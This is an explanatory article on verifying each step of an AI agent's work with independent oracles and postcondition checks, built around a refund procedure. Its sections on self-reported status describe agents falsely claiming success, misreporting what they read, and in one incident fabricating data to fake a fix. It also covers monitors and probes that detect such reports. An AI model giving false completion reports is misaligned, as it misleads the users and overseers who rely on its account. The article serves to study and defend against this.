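# Checking Each Step of an AI Agent's Work: Independent Oracles and Self-Reported Status

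## Steps, statuses and oracles

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools over several turns to carry out a task. A tool is any function the model can call, such as a shell command, a database query or a request to a payment service. Much of the work that companies give agents consists of procedures. A procedure is a series of steps, each with an intended result that later steps may depend on. A person or program has to keep track of each step's status, which can be pending, done, failed or unverified.

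The easiest way to fill in a step's status is to use the agent's self-report, which is its own statement about the step, in prose or in a structured field. The alternative is to use an oracle, a term from software testing for a procedure that decides whether a result is correct. An oracle takes more work because someone has to define a correct result and find data that shows whether the agent achieved it.

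Take a refund procedure at an online shop, which an agent follows whenever a customer writes in with a complaint:

1. Identify the order.
2. Read the customer's earlier tickets (logged support requests) and report any sign of abuse.
3. Decide whether policy allows a refund.
4. Pay the refund.
5. Update the order record.
6. Email the customer an explanation.

### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text, so it cannot make a payment. The harness, which is the software around the model, acts by running the model's tool calls. It also keeps the model's context and decides whether the run continues. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent that runs on a user's own machine. Other agents are built around the same loop.

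The harness assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of available tools with their parameters, and the user's message, then sends it to the model. The model outputs either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, which names a tool and gives its arguments. If the output is a request, the harness runs the tool, appends the request and the result to the prompt, and queries the model again. In the refund procedure, the model might request a search for orders under the customer's email address. The harness runs the search and adds the matching rows to the next prompt, and the model uses them to choose its next request. A single user message can lead to hundreds of these rounds. The recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and tool results is called the trajectory.

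When the model produces a message without a tool call, the loop stops and the harness hands control back to the user. Bolin's example is a message telling the user that the agent has added the file they asked for. The basic loop doesn't compare the message with the contents of the disk, so the turn would end the same way if the model wrote that message without creating the file. Nowicki and Bhat (2026), in *Outcomes*, a guide for developers who build on Anthropic's Claude models, warn that agents "are good at producing things that look done".

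### Where a harness keeps a step's status

In the basic loop, the text of the conversation only implies a step's status. This is fragile because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a Codex conversation passes a set length, the harness replaces it with a shorter list of items representing what has happened so far, and a remark about step 2 from forty messages earlier may be lost. Codex also offers the model a planning tool, `update_plan`, which gives the list of steps a fixed structure, but the model still supplies the contents.

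Other storage outlasts the model's context. Codex saves each conversation in a SQLite database on disk so that a user can resume it after the program restarts, according to the developer blog post *How the Codex CLI Agentic Loop Works in Detail* (2026). For coding jobs that run over many sessions, Anthropic had one agent turn a product specification into a task list and a second agent implement the tasks one feature at a time, leaving files behind for the next session. A third-party summary of that design, *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, describes a file of requirements, often more than 200, each initially marked `passes: false`, and a log in which the agents record what they have done. AI Engineer (2026), on its page for a conference talk about the same pattern, says these flags record whether features pass their tests.

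The summary also reports that agents often marked features as complete without testing them end to end. A flag in a file is easier to find and lasts longer than a remark in a conversation, but it is still a self-report if the agent sets it on its own judgement.

### Oracles in software testing

Programmers had to deal with unchecked results long before agents existed. Cem Kaner, who taught software testing, recalls in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* that he first learned to test by comparing a program's result with an expected result, called the oracle. Testers later extended the word to reference programs that generate expected results.

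*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015), the standard survey of the subject, traces the term "test oracle" to a 1978 paper by William Howden. It defines an oracle as a partial function from a sequence of stimuli and observations to true or false, meaning that the oracle may be undefined for some sequences. An observation is anything a tester can detect and interpret, including the state of a database, the running time or the power a machine consumes, so an oracle can use evidence other than the text a program prints.

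In 1982 Elaine Weyuker called programs non-testable if nobody can practically check their output. Barr and colleagues quote her on programs "written in order to determine the answer in the first place", which nobody would need if the answer were already known. Davis and Weyuker proposed a workaround called a pseudo-oracle, a second program written by a different team to do the same job. The tester runs both programs, and if their outputs differ, at least one program is wrong. Matching outputs are weaker evidence that the programs are right, since two teams can make the same mistake.

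Barr and colleagues collected 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 and sorted them by where knowledge of the right answer comes from. The largest group, 317 publications, concerns specified oracles, which rely on a description of correct behaviour that a machine can evaluate. These descriptions often include postconditions, statements that must be true after an operation if it was done correctly. For a function that sorts a list, the postcondition is that the output is in order and contains exactly the elements of the input. Many programs have no such specification, and existing ones soon fall out of date. A specification can also be so abstract that it is hard to match to a program's concrete output.

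A derived oracle (245 publications) takes its criterion from the documentation, an earlier version of the program, a second implementation, or a known relation between runs. Testers call the last of these a metamorphic relation. For example, since e^a × e^(−a) = 1 for every a, a tester can run an exponential function on 0.3 and −0.3 and check that the product is 1, without knowing what either result should be. Derived criteria can be wrong. The tool Daikon watches a program run and infers rules that seem to always hold, which people then filter by hand. In a study that Barr and colleagues cite, people misjudged half of the incorrect rules.

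Implicit oracles (76 publications) work without any information about what the program is for, because they check for events such as crashes, deadlocks and buffer overflows, which are nearly always faults. They are easy to reuse but catch only blatant failures, and even a crash can be the desired result in a system built to find crashes.

The remaining 56 publications cover the case where no automatic oracle exists and a person has to judge the output. They describe ways to reduce that person's effort, such as shortening test cases or replacing random strings with readable ones, which people judge faster and more accurately.

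Barr and colleagues also credit Alan Turing with first seeing the need to separate the tester from the developer. In his scheme, the developer writes assertions (statements that should hold at given points in the program) and the tester checks them. For agents the separation has to go further, because an oracle for an agent's step is independent only if the agent doesn't control the criterion, the evidence (the data the oracle reads) or the verdict. An independent oracle can still pass a wrong result or fail a right one.

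### Why agents make the problem harder

An agent's task usually has many correct outputs, whereas a sorting function has only one for each input. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, call correctness for agents "distributional rather than point-valued", meaning that the same request can produce different and equally acceptable responses, and what counts as acceptable may depend on who is asking. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, lists four properties of language models that make correctness hard to judge: open-ended outputs, several valid responses to one input, high sensitivity to context, and variation from run to run. He adds that human labellers may not agree on what counts as correct.

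Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, an independent researcher's report on his own testing framework, puts this formally. A step is a tuple of an action, the tool used (if any), an output and a cost. Because the agent is stochastic, running it on one input gives a probability distribution over sequences of such steps. The ordinary test f(x) = y therefore gives way to

P[f(x) ⊨ φ] ≥ θ,

which requires that the output satisfy some property φ with a probability of at least θ. That is a sensible way to test an agent before deployment. A status is a narrower matter, because it concerns one step in one run. A shop that knows its agent pays refunds correctly 95 times in 100 still does not know whether today's customer got the money. What carries over from Bhardwaj's formula is φ, a property that many different outputs can satisfy.

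Finding the right φ is difficult, and test writers often make it too strict. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes how Opus 4.5, given a flight-booking problem from the benchmark τ²-bench, found a loophole in the airline's policy. The model failed the test as written, though Anthropic judged its solution better for the customer. An audit of another benchmark, Terminal-Bench, found that a task could ask for a script without specifying a location, while the test looked for it at one particular path.

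The other difficulty is that each step changes the conditions of the next. An agent acts on its environment, reads the result and acts again, often for more than 40 steps when fixing an issue in a software project. Huo and colleagues point out that an early reasoning error can spread through every later step and become visible only at the end. A conventional program often stops with an error at the point of failure, whereas an agent can carry on without any sign of trouble. Suppose the customer has two recent orders and the agent picks the wrong one in step 1. It may then apply the policy correctly, pay the exact price and update the matching record. Each of these later steps is correct given its input, but none of them meets the customer's request because they all concern the wrong order.

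### Three questions about a step

"The refund is done" can mean at least three things, and an oracle that settles one of them may leave the others open.

- Did the agent carry out the action?
- Did the action have its intended effect?
- Was it the right action?

Anthropic separates the transcript of a run from its outcome, the final state of the environment. An agent may end by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome depends on whether a reservation exists in the database. The transcript and the outcome can differ even when the agent says nothing false. For example, a payment service may accept an agent's refund request at noon and reject it an hour later, so the customer still has no money even though the agent made the request. The final state can also be right when the agent did nothing, for instance because an employee had already entered the refund in the order record that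 morning.

Answering the third question requires a standard from outside both the trajectory and the database, such as the shop's policy or the customer's actual request. A payment that reached the right account on time was still the wrong action if the policy did not allow it.

Anthropic's post includes an illustrative test of a support agent handling a refund, and its graders touch on all three questions. One grader requires the agent to call the refund tool with an amount of at most 100. Another requires the refund's status in the system to be "processed". A third uses a language model to judge, among other things, whether the agent's reply is based on the policy text it retrieved. This third grader comes closest to testing whether the refund was right, but a reply can be based on the policy text and still misread it.

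### One run of the refund procedure

Suppose a customer writes that a kettle they bought twelve days ago for 60 euros arrived cracked. The shop's policy is to refund damaged goods within 30 days, but to refer accounts with signs of abuse to an employee. The agent works through the procedure and finally reports that all six steps are complete.

| Step | Agent's self-report | What happened | Done? |
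|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the order | Done | The agent found the order for the kettle | Yes |
| 2. Read earlier tickets, report abuse | Done, no sign of abuse | The agent listed three earlier tickets by title and opened none of them | No |
| 3. Decide under the policy | Done, refund allowed | The agent read the policy and reached the correct decision | Yes |
| 4. Pay the refund | Done | 60 euros reached the customer's card | Yes |
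| 5. Update the order record | Done | The database returned an error, and the record still shows no refund | No |
| 6. Email an explanation | Done | The customer received an email with the correct amount and reason | Yes |

This is a false success because the agent claims completion but the state of the environment shows otherwise. The two missing steps fail different checks, since the agent sent the update in step 5 but it had no effect, while the agent never did the reading in step 2.

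The three tickets happen to be harmless (a late parcel, a lost password, a question about an invoice), so the decision in step 3 and the payment were both correct. If they had been complaints about three other cracked kettles, the same sequence of tool calls would have sent money to an account that should have been referred to an employee.

The failure in step 5 is visible in the shop's records. An employee who opens the order tomorrow will see a delivered kettle and no refund, and may well refund the customer a second time. The failure in step 2 left no such evidence in the records, and the agent would have written the same "no sign of abuse" if it had read all three tickets.

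## What happens when the agent reports its own status

In the refund run, the agent reported finishing six steps but had finished only four. If the harness copies that report into its list of steps, the shop's records will show the procedure as complete.

### From a "done" signal to a recorded status

A harness needs some signal for when to stop running the model, and most harnesses take it from the model. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) surveyed 17 widely used agent frameworks, the software libraries developers use to build harnesses. Thirteen of them stop on something the model generates, and three stop on state that the framework itself keeps. The last one's documentation doesn't explain how a normal run ends. Wang and colleagues chose the frameworks for coverage and did not sample them, so the count shows that stopping on model output is common but doesn't measure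 how common it is.

The signal that ends a run varies. CAMEL stops when a generated message contains the string `CAMEL_TASK_DONE`. Hugging Face's smolagents gives the model a `final_answer` tool, which ends the run when called. OpenAI's and Anthropic's developer kits, like Codex, stop at the first message without a tool call, so a passing remark about progress ends the run just as a final report would. When Wang and colleagues tried this rule on a set of test scenarios, 45.5% of runs stalled because the agent wrote text when it should have acted.

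The harness may record a status the agent never claimed. In OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, a reply with text and no tool call sets the run's status to `FINISHED`, which the code defines as meaning the agent has completed the current task. OpenHands also has a `STUCK` status, but only a separate detector assigns it. An agent that stops halfway to comment on its progress therefore gets the same status as one that has completed the task.

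In other runs the agent does make the claim, and it is false. Wang and colleagues give an example from τ²-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. One mode of the telecom tasks has no simulated customer, and the agent ends the run itself by calling a function named `done()`. In the example, the task required a data connection of at least 200 megabits per second, but the connection ran at 27.5. The model called `done()` anyway, and the harness stopped the run without comparing the two speeds. GPT-4.1 called `done()` and scored zero on 63 of the 114 telecom tasks in this mode, and GPT-5.5 did so on 30. A zero alone doesn't prove a false claim, as Wang and colleagues point out. An agent with no other way to end a run might also call `done()` to give up.

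If the procedure has further steps, the agent's claim stays in the prompt alongside the tool results, and the model reads both when it chooses its next action. In the refund run, the decision in step 3 relied on the unfounded "no sign of abuse" from step 2. An agent can also rely on an unfounded claim from a subagent, a separate run of a model that does part of the work and reports back. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) quotes the system card for Claude Opus 5, the document Anthropic published about the model's behaviour and safety. Anthropic acknowledges there that the model can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them.

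### How often a claimed success is false

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026), a single-author workshop paper, measured false success on two benchmarks. The larger set of runs comes from τ²-bench, in which a language model plays a customer and the agent reads and changes a database through tools. A program scores each run 1 if the final state matches the task's specification and 0 otherwise. Advani collected 9,876 runs from the public leaderboard by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro; 8,146 succeeded and 1,730 failed.

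Advani then sorted the failures by searching the agent's last message for set phrases. A run counted as a false success if the message included wording such as "successfully" or "has been processed", and as an honest failure if it included wording such as "I cannot" or "transferring you to a human". Messages with both kinds of wording or neither counted as ambiguous.

| Setting | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
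|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| τ²-bench, retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| τ²-bench, telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| AppWorld, two agent designs | 1,879 | 76% | 24% | none |

Across the three τ²-bench domains, honest failures made up 43.5% of all failures and false successes 35.6%. But nearly half of the honest failures came from telecom, and false success was the most common kind of failure in the other two domains. The rate also varied widely by model, with false success making up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of those of Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before it answers.

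The telecom figure may be low because the simulated customer can also check the state of the phone and the account, so a customer whose phone still doesn't work can contradict the agent before the conversation ends. Advani treats this as a hypothesis because the benchmark has only one such domain and it produced just 15 false successes. Alternatively, telecom agents may have more occasion to write the phrases that count as honest failure, because the correct outcome for 20 of the 114 tasks includes a transfer to a human. Running the same telecom tasks with and without the simulated customer, which τ²-bench allows, would be a more direct test.

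The phrase search also makes the percentages less reliable, because it checks the wording of the claim, while the score covers the whole task. For example, an agent asked to cancel and refund an order might cancel it, truthfully write that it "has been cancelled", and forget the refund. That run counts as a false success. A failed run that ends with the agent asking "shall I proceed?" counts as an honest failure, although the agent hasn't admitted failing. Advani checked 200 of the labels by hand and agreed with 91.5% of them, but that sample left out the ambiguous fifth of the failures.

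AppWorld avoids the problem of wording because the agent finishes by writing `success` or `fail` to a status field in a database. Its tasks take place in simulated personal apps, such as email, payments and shopping, and a program tests the state of the apps afterward. The public AppWorld runs come from much older models (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA 3 and DeepSeekCoder) in four agent designs. Two of the designs wrote a status in 2,602 runs, and it was `success` every time. Advani excluded those two designs because a field that always has the same value carries no information. The other two sometimes wrote `fail`, but they wrote `success` in 75.8% of the failed runs where they wrote a status.

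These percentages are shares of failed runs, which a harness can't identify from the agent's report. A more useful figure is the share of success claims that are false. By Advani's counts, the two remaining AppWorld designs wrote `success` 2,014 times and were wrong 1,425 times, or 71%. On τ²-bench, there were 616 false successes and 8,146 runs that succeeded. If every successful run also ended with a claim of success, about 7% of the claims were false. Most of the gap exists because the τ²-bench agents failed far less often. A smaller part exists because they claimed success in a smaller share of their failed runs.

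### Looking for false success in the transcript

A common way to monitor agents is to have another language model, called a judge, read the trajectory and decide whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five judges on 295 τ²-bench trajectories with several prompts. Each judge gave a verdict on whether the agent had completed the task and a confidence level for that verdict, which together give a suspicion score for every run.

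The metric is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true success. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The best result across all judges and prompts was 0.640, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when Advani removed the agent's closing message from the transcript. The same judge scored 0.632 when given the task's full specification, including the expected actions.

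Advani argues that the judges took confident language as evidence of completion. On a scale from 0 to 1, three judges rated runs with completion phrases 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete than runs with admissions of failure, regardless of the actual outcome. Consistent with this explanation, hiding the closing message improved four of the five judges, but the gains were small and the fifth got slightly worse. All five judges are older than today's best models, so the ceiling of 0.65 may not hold for current models.

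Simple text classifiers did better than the judges. They count the words and word pairs in a trajectory, give more weight to rarer ones, and learn from labelled examples which ones are associated with false success. On tasks absent from the training data, one such classifier reached an AUROC of 0.83. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. Half of the flagged runs were false alarms.

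The classifier learns how failed and successful runs tend to read in one domain, without checking whether a refund exists. Its AUROC fell to about 0.69 when Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse. With 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain, one version recovered to 0.83. Labelling those examples requires some other way to find out which runs succeeded, so the classifier depends on an oracle for training even if it works without one afterwards. Advani recommends using it to choose which runs a person should review, and comparing the trajectory with the environment's state where the stakes are higher.

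All the runs in the AppWorld comparison had failed, so its scores measure how well each method separates false successes from admitted failures. The classifier scored 0.95 and the best judge 0.54, an even larger gap. But a harness could already separate the two groups by reading the status field, and a judge that correctly answered "not completed" every time, with equal confidence, would score 0.5. Neither score measures how well a monitor would find false successes among true successes.

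### Reports in the middle of a task

The agent must also report the correct status throughout a procedure. To measure this, Wang and colleagues changed the agent's instructions in τ²-bench to require a tag for the current stage at the end of every message to the customer. The agent could report that it still needed information, was ready to act, had changed something but not finished, or had completed the task.

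To find the true stage, a program takes the conversation up to a given message, replays it in a fresh copy of the environment and reads the resulting state. If nothing has changed, the task is in one of the two stages before action, and the program accepts either tag because the state is the same in both. If something has changed but not all of the task's conditions hold, the task is under way. If they all hold, the task is complete, unless it also requires a transfer to a human that hasn't happened. The program determines the stage before it reads the agent's tag.

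Eleven models ran on all the telecom tasks, and four of them usually left the tag out. The table shows the share of reports that were correct for four OpenAI models that usually included it, from oldest to newest.

| Model | Before acting | Task under way | Task complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, wrapper removed | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
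| GPT-6 Astra, wrapper removed | 99.6% | 100% | 48.1% |

GPT-5.5 almost always reported its status correctly before it acted and usually did at the end, but in between its reports were wrong nearly nine times in ten. Its accuracy fell from 21.7% in the first fifth of that middle period to 7.3% in the last fifth. Among the five models that did worst in the middle, 82 to 90% of the wrong but readable status tags named a pre-action stage that the agent had already left. The other 10 to 18% declared the task complete too early. A harness that relies on these reports might repeat a step, such as a payment, when a report is outdated, and would skip the remaining work when a report is premature.

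GPT-6 Astra wrapped every reply in JSON, a format for structured data, but the study's parser required a plain tag at the end of the text. Its score under the strict rule was therefore zero at every stage, and a harness with the same parser would have received no usable status. With the wrapper removed, all 726 of its reports during the task were correct, but only 65 of 135 were correct once the task was complete. The other 70 named an earlier stage.

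Astra seems to have used a stricter definition of "complete" than the benchmark did. It never reported completion after handing a customer over to a human. Every completion report, including all 65 correct ones, came after the customer had written something like "fixed" or "thanks". Wang and colleagues found these confirmations with a keyword search and don't claim to have identified the cause. But waiting for the customer to confirm is a sensible policy for a telephone repair, and part of the 48.1% may reflect the difference between the two definitions.

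In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues used short scripted tasks that let them choose where a report was due. Accuracy again dropped in the middle for most models, but the models usually failed by omitting the report or making a tool call instead, and less often by reporting the wrong stage. Telling the model the true stage in the prompt generally didn't close the gap. A reminder at the end of the prompt raised the share of correct responses by at most 9.3 percentage points.

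A successful outcome can hide inaccurate status reports. In one run, GPT-5.5 solved the customer's problem even though both of its reports during the task had indicated that it had not yet acted. A harness that checks only the end state would miss this, and one that used the reports to choose the next step might have disrupted the run.

### Claims about reading

τ²-bench and AppWorld score a run by comparing the agent's result with the state of a database. This comparison would miss the failure in step 2 of the refund run, which left no trace in the shop's records. To test agents' claims about their own work, Smyth and colleagues asked coding agents to review collections of files, then compared each final report with the log of tool calls.

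They ran eight proprietary models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in their makers' own command-line tools, and four open-weight models in Claude Code. The five scenarios, each with 100 to 519 files, were a security audit of a billing service, a review of cloud infrastructure, a decision on whether to release a payments service, a check of mathematical proofs, and a plan for a software team's next two weeks of work. Each model attempted each scenario 20 times, except that Gemini refused the three scenarios about code, which left 1,140 runs. Every scenario's files fit in the context window of every proprietary model, so those models could in principle have read everything.

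A file counted as read if the agent's tool results contained at least one line that appeared in no other file. Even by this lenient rule, agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared the agent's report with the list of unread files. In 52.8% of the incomplete runs the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, in 27.5% it didn't mention the gap, and in the remaining 19.6% it disclosed the gap. Smyth and colleagues call the first two kinds of report misleading. The combined share of misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. When the judge repeated its verdict eight times, it was fully consistent on 91.1% of these runs, so its verdicts are stable, though they could still be wrong.

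Some of the claims were plainly false. Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proofs and reported having read all 240 in full. Other claims were true but could mislead. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, and a reader would probably assume that it had read them all, but it had opened only 136. By contrast, one run of Claude Opus 5 stated that it had read 74 of the proofs line by line and named the unread ones as the main gap in its report.

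Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects in each scenario, such as a fraud alarm with its response switched off, to see whether skipping files mattered. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, 76.8%, but their readers knew that someone still had to check the rest.

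In a further experiment with six of the models, requiring agents to use subagents reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600. But the share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, mostly because of the Claude models. A harness that requires subagents therefore still can't rely on its agents to report what is missing.

These rates come from demanding reviews and don't carry over to agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues designed the scenarios by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. They also report that simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. AI developers track the behaviour too. According to the paper, Anthropic's system cards for the Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming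 success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding work. Smyth and colleagues also cite an analysis of 20,574 real coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the cases of misalignment between agent and developer.

Ordinary users have met the same problem. The news site Common Dreams (2026) described a study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, that gathered nearly 700 incidents from posts on the social network X between October 2025 and March 2026. They cover many kinds of apparent deception, including agents that pretended to have finished tasks or falsely claimed to have fixed code. In one, an agent called CofounderGPT repeatedly reported that it had repaired a dashboard, then invented data to make the repair look real. Incidents became nearly five times as frequent over the period, but more people may also have been using agents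 and posting about them. The collection can't show how often agents deceive users, because nobody knows how many uneventful runs went unposted.

### Why agents make false reports

An agent might lose track of what it has done, repeat the phrases with which such tasks usually end, follow habits from training that rewarded the appearance of success, or try to deceive the user. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, define a false completion report in a way that fits all of these. Let φ_exec be 1 if the trajectory τ shows that the agent completed the user's request x, and 0 otherwise. Let φ_report be 1 if the final report R claims or strongly implies completion. The report is unfaithful when

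φ_exec(x, τ) < φ_report(x, R).

Xu and colleagues treat this as a mismatch between two records and don't infer intention from it. The transcripts in the other studies also show only a mismatch, but some of the evidence bears on the causes.

Losing track could plausibly explain GPT-5.5's outdated reports in the middle of a task, although Wang and colleagues warn that the tags don't show what the model represents internally. It explains false success less well, because outdated reports mostly understate progress while a false success overstates it. Losing track is also a poor explanation for the proof review in which Claude Sonnet 5 claimed 240 files, since an agent that has opened one file has very little to keep track of.

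Learned phrases probably contribute in customer service, where conversations often end with "your refund has been processed". Advani found that Qwen3-Max-Thinking's reasoning contained arguments for why the requested action should have succeeded, but no check on whether it had. In the proof review, Smyth and colleagues similarly found that agents that approved a defective proof restated its faulty step in the correct, familiar form, then reported having checked the argument line by line. These agents had the file but described the text they would have expected. Learned phrases can't be the whole explanation, though, because the AppWorld agents wrote a one-word status with no closing message and still reported the wrong status in most of their failures.

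The evidence that training causes misleading reports is mostly indirect. If a grader sees only the final report, admitting a gap is likely to score lower than claiming full coverage, so training favours the claim. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI gave this kind of explanation for false claims by its earlier model o3. OpenAI responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Alternatively, the training tasks may have been so easy that models always did the work they reported, so training never separated doing the work from claiming it. Smyth and colleagues tested neither explanation. A test could train two copies of a model, one graded on its whole trajectory and the other only on its report, and compare their claims.

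Some false reports may come from a misunderstanding about whether the agent is reporting on its own part or the whole task. In an experiment on nine models, Wang and colleagues left a task unfinished but took away the tool needed to finish it and assigned the remaining step to another system. False reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%. The task was unfinished in both cases, so the models' reports depended on whether anything was left for them to do. An agent that means "my part is finished" isn't necessarily deceiving anyone, but a harness that records the whole task as done will still be wrong.

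A false status report is deceptive only if the model represents the work as undone and reports it as done to make the user believe it. Asking the agent afterwards doesn't settle this, because its answer is another self-report. When its user complained, for example, CofounderGPT replied that it hadn't thought of its claims as lying and had been rushing to stop the user from being angry.

Looking inside the model could provide better evidence. Xu and colleagues recorded the internal activations of three small open models over 3,210 runs, 940 of which ended in an unfaithful report. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict these reports from the activations. On average its AUROC was 0.086 higher than that of the best language-model judge, and it could raise a warning before the agent had written its report. The activations therefore contain information related to the coming false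 claim, but this doesn't establish that the model knows the claim is false. All the unfaithful runs came from environments with missing files or broken tools, so the probe may partly detect that a tool has failed.

The probe is useful even without an answer to that question. When its score passed a threshold, Xu and colleagues had the harness prompt the agent to check its claims against its history and correct them. This reduced unfaithful reports by 40.6% on average.

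## Writing a check for a step

Judges, classifiers and probes estimate how likely an agent's report is to be true. A shop can instead check the payment service's records to see whether a customer got their refund, and the result doesn't depend on how the agent words its report. Before a program can do this, someone has to turn "pay the refund" into a condition that is either true or false.

### From an instruction to a postcondition

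*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes a tool call as a tuple (a, r, S, S′), where a is the action, r is the response the agent receives, and S and S′ are the states of the world before and after. The response may not match the change from S to S′. A request can time out after the server has carried it out, and an operation with several parts can return a success code when only some of them worked. Many harnesses still treat r as accurate. A postcondition tests the resulting state instead of r. It is a function C(S′) that equals 1 if S′ shows every intended effect of the action, and 0 otherwise.

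For step 4 of the refund procedure, writing C takes five decisions:

1. **Name the intended result.** The customer gets back what they paid for the kettle. "Call the refund tool" names an action, which can fail to have this result.
2. **State it as a postcondition.** The payment service holds exactly one completed refund for this order, for the full price, to the card the customer paid with.
3. **Find where to observe it.** The payment service's own records are the best place. The shop's order record is weaker evidence because the agent writes to it in step 5.
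4. **Fix the expected value before the step runs.** The harness reads the price, 60 euros, from the order before the agent pays anything.
5. **Say what must not change.** The customer's other orders get no refund, and the price in the order record stays the same.

A postcondition that covers only part of the result will pass unfinished work. One of Mansoor and colleagues' test tasks asks an agent to update an invoice row, create a matching record and set that record's status to `RECORDED`. They write the postcondition as

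C(S′) = [row exists] ∧ [row.invoice_id = a.invoice_id] ∧ [row.amount = a.amount].

A check for only the first clause would accept a row that an interrupted write had left half empty, so they add the other two. The formula still does not include the record or its status, so an agent could satisfy it without finishing the task.

The last clause also shows why the expected value should come from somewhere other than the agent. The value a.amount is an argument in the agent's own call, so the clause is true if the agent asks for 600 euros and the row shows 600. That is enough for Mansoor and colleagues, who want to know whether a call took effect before the harness repeats it, but it doesn't establish whether 600 was the right amount.

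Where a check looks matters most when the agent can create its own evidence. *StateAct* (2026) describes a checker for agents that operate desktop programs. The checker reads the saved result, such as the calendar's stored data or the formulas in a spreadsheet, and rejects evidence found only in a side file that the agent made. If an agent is asked to update a spreadsheet and writes the correct totals to a new file, the spreadsheet still hasn't been updated.

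Sometimes a check can't yet determine whether a step succeeded. A payment service may take a few minutes to show a refund, and a harness that reads the records too early may treat the refund as failed and issue it again. Mansoor and colleagues therefore let a check return true, false or unknown, and the harness waits and reads again when the result is unknown. Repeating a check is safe only if the check itself changes nothing.

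Such checks can also correct what the agent believes. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) reports an experiment in which a tool's response could contradict the actual state. Over 144 matched pairs, postcondition checks raised the score for correct final claims by an average of 0.28, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.18 to 0.38. In 27 further pairs, where the work had only partly succeeded but the response overstated it, the gain was 0.52. In the 144 pairs, the gain was 0.48 for DeepSeek, 0.35 for Qwen and zero for GPT. The GPT model may have shown no gain because it already made correct claims or because it ignored the checks.

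### Forms of check

The refund check is a state query, which reads a value from the system the step should have changed. A state query works when a system other than the agent holds the result.

When the result is a file or a data structure, a schema or type test can check its form. *Who Holds the Pen?* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that must produce an array of numbers. The check requires the array to be at a given path, with the right shape and data type and only finite values, so an array of zeros could pass.

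An executable test runs what the agent made. If the agent wrote a script that calculates refunds, the harness can run it on a few orders whose correct refunds are known. This checks behaviour as well as form, but only for those orders.

Recomputation derives the result again from the source data, preferably by a different route. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems*, give a good example from a mathematics olympiad. The question is which real x can never solve

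(1 + a)x⁴ + x³ − (3a + 2)x² − 4a = 0,

whatever the value of a. The agent solved the equation for a, saw that the denominator is zero at x = 2 and x = −2, and gave both as answers. A language model that reviewed this argument accepted it. The recomputation instead put each answer back into the original equation. At x = 2 the left side is 16 for every a, so 2 never solves it. At x = −2 the left side is 0 for every a, so −2 always solves it and the agent's answer was wrong.

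The remaining form compares the state before and after the step. It needs more preparation because the harness has to save the earlier state, but it is the only one of the five that can show a change.

### Requiring a change and protecting everything else

If an employee has already refunded the kettle, a check on the final state alone will pass an agent that did nothing. Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) call this the "no-op loophole" in *Task-State Governance*. Their system, TaskVM, checks agents that click and type in an application's graphical interface.

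TaskVM describes a task by its desired state, the facts it must preserve, and the state it observes on the screen. To postpone a project briefing by a day, for example, the agent has to change the calendar entry and the team announcement but leave a flight booking alone. The basic condition for success is

(S_observed ⊨ S_desired) ∧ (S_observed ⊨ S_preserve),

where ⊨ means "satisfies". To close the loophole, Yang and colleagues also require visible evidence that the change took place. Written as a postcondition, the full requirement is

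C(S) = 0, C(S′) = 1, and p(S′) = p(S) for every protected field p.

Evaluating C before step 4 also lets the harness stop the agent from paying a second refund if one has already been completed. But a change from 0 to 1 doesn't show that the agent paid the refund, because an employee could have paid it in the same minute. Connecting the change to the agent requires a record of the tool call.

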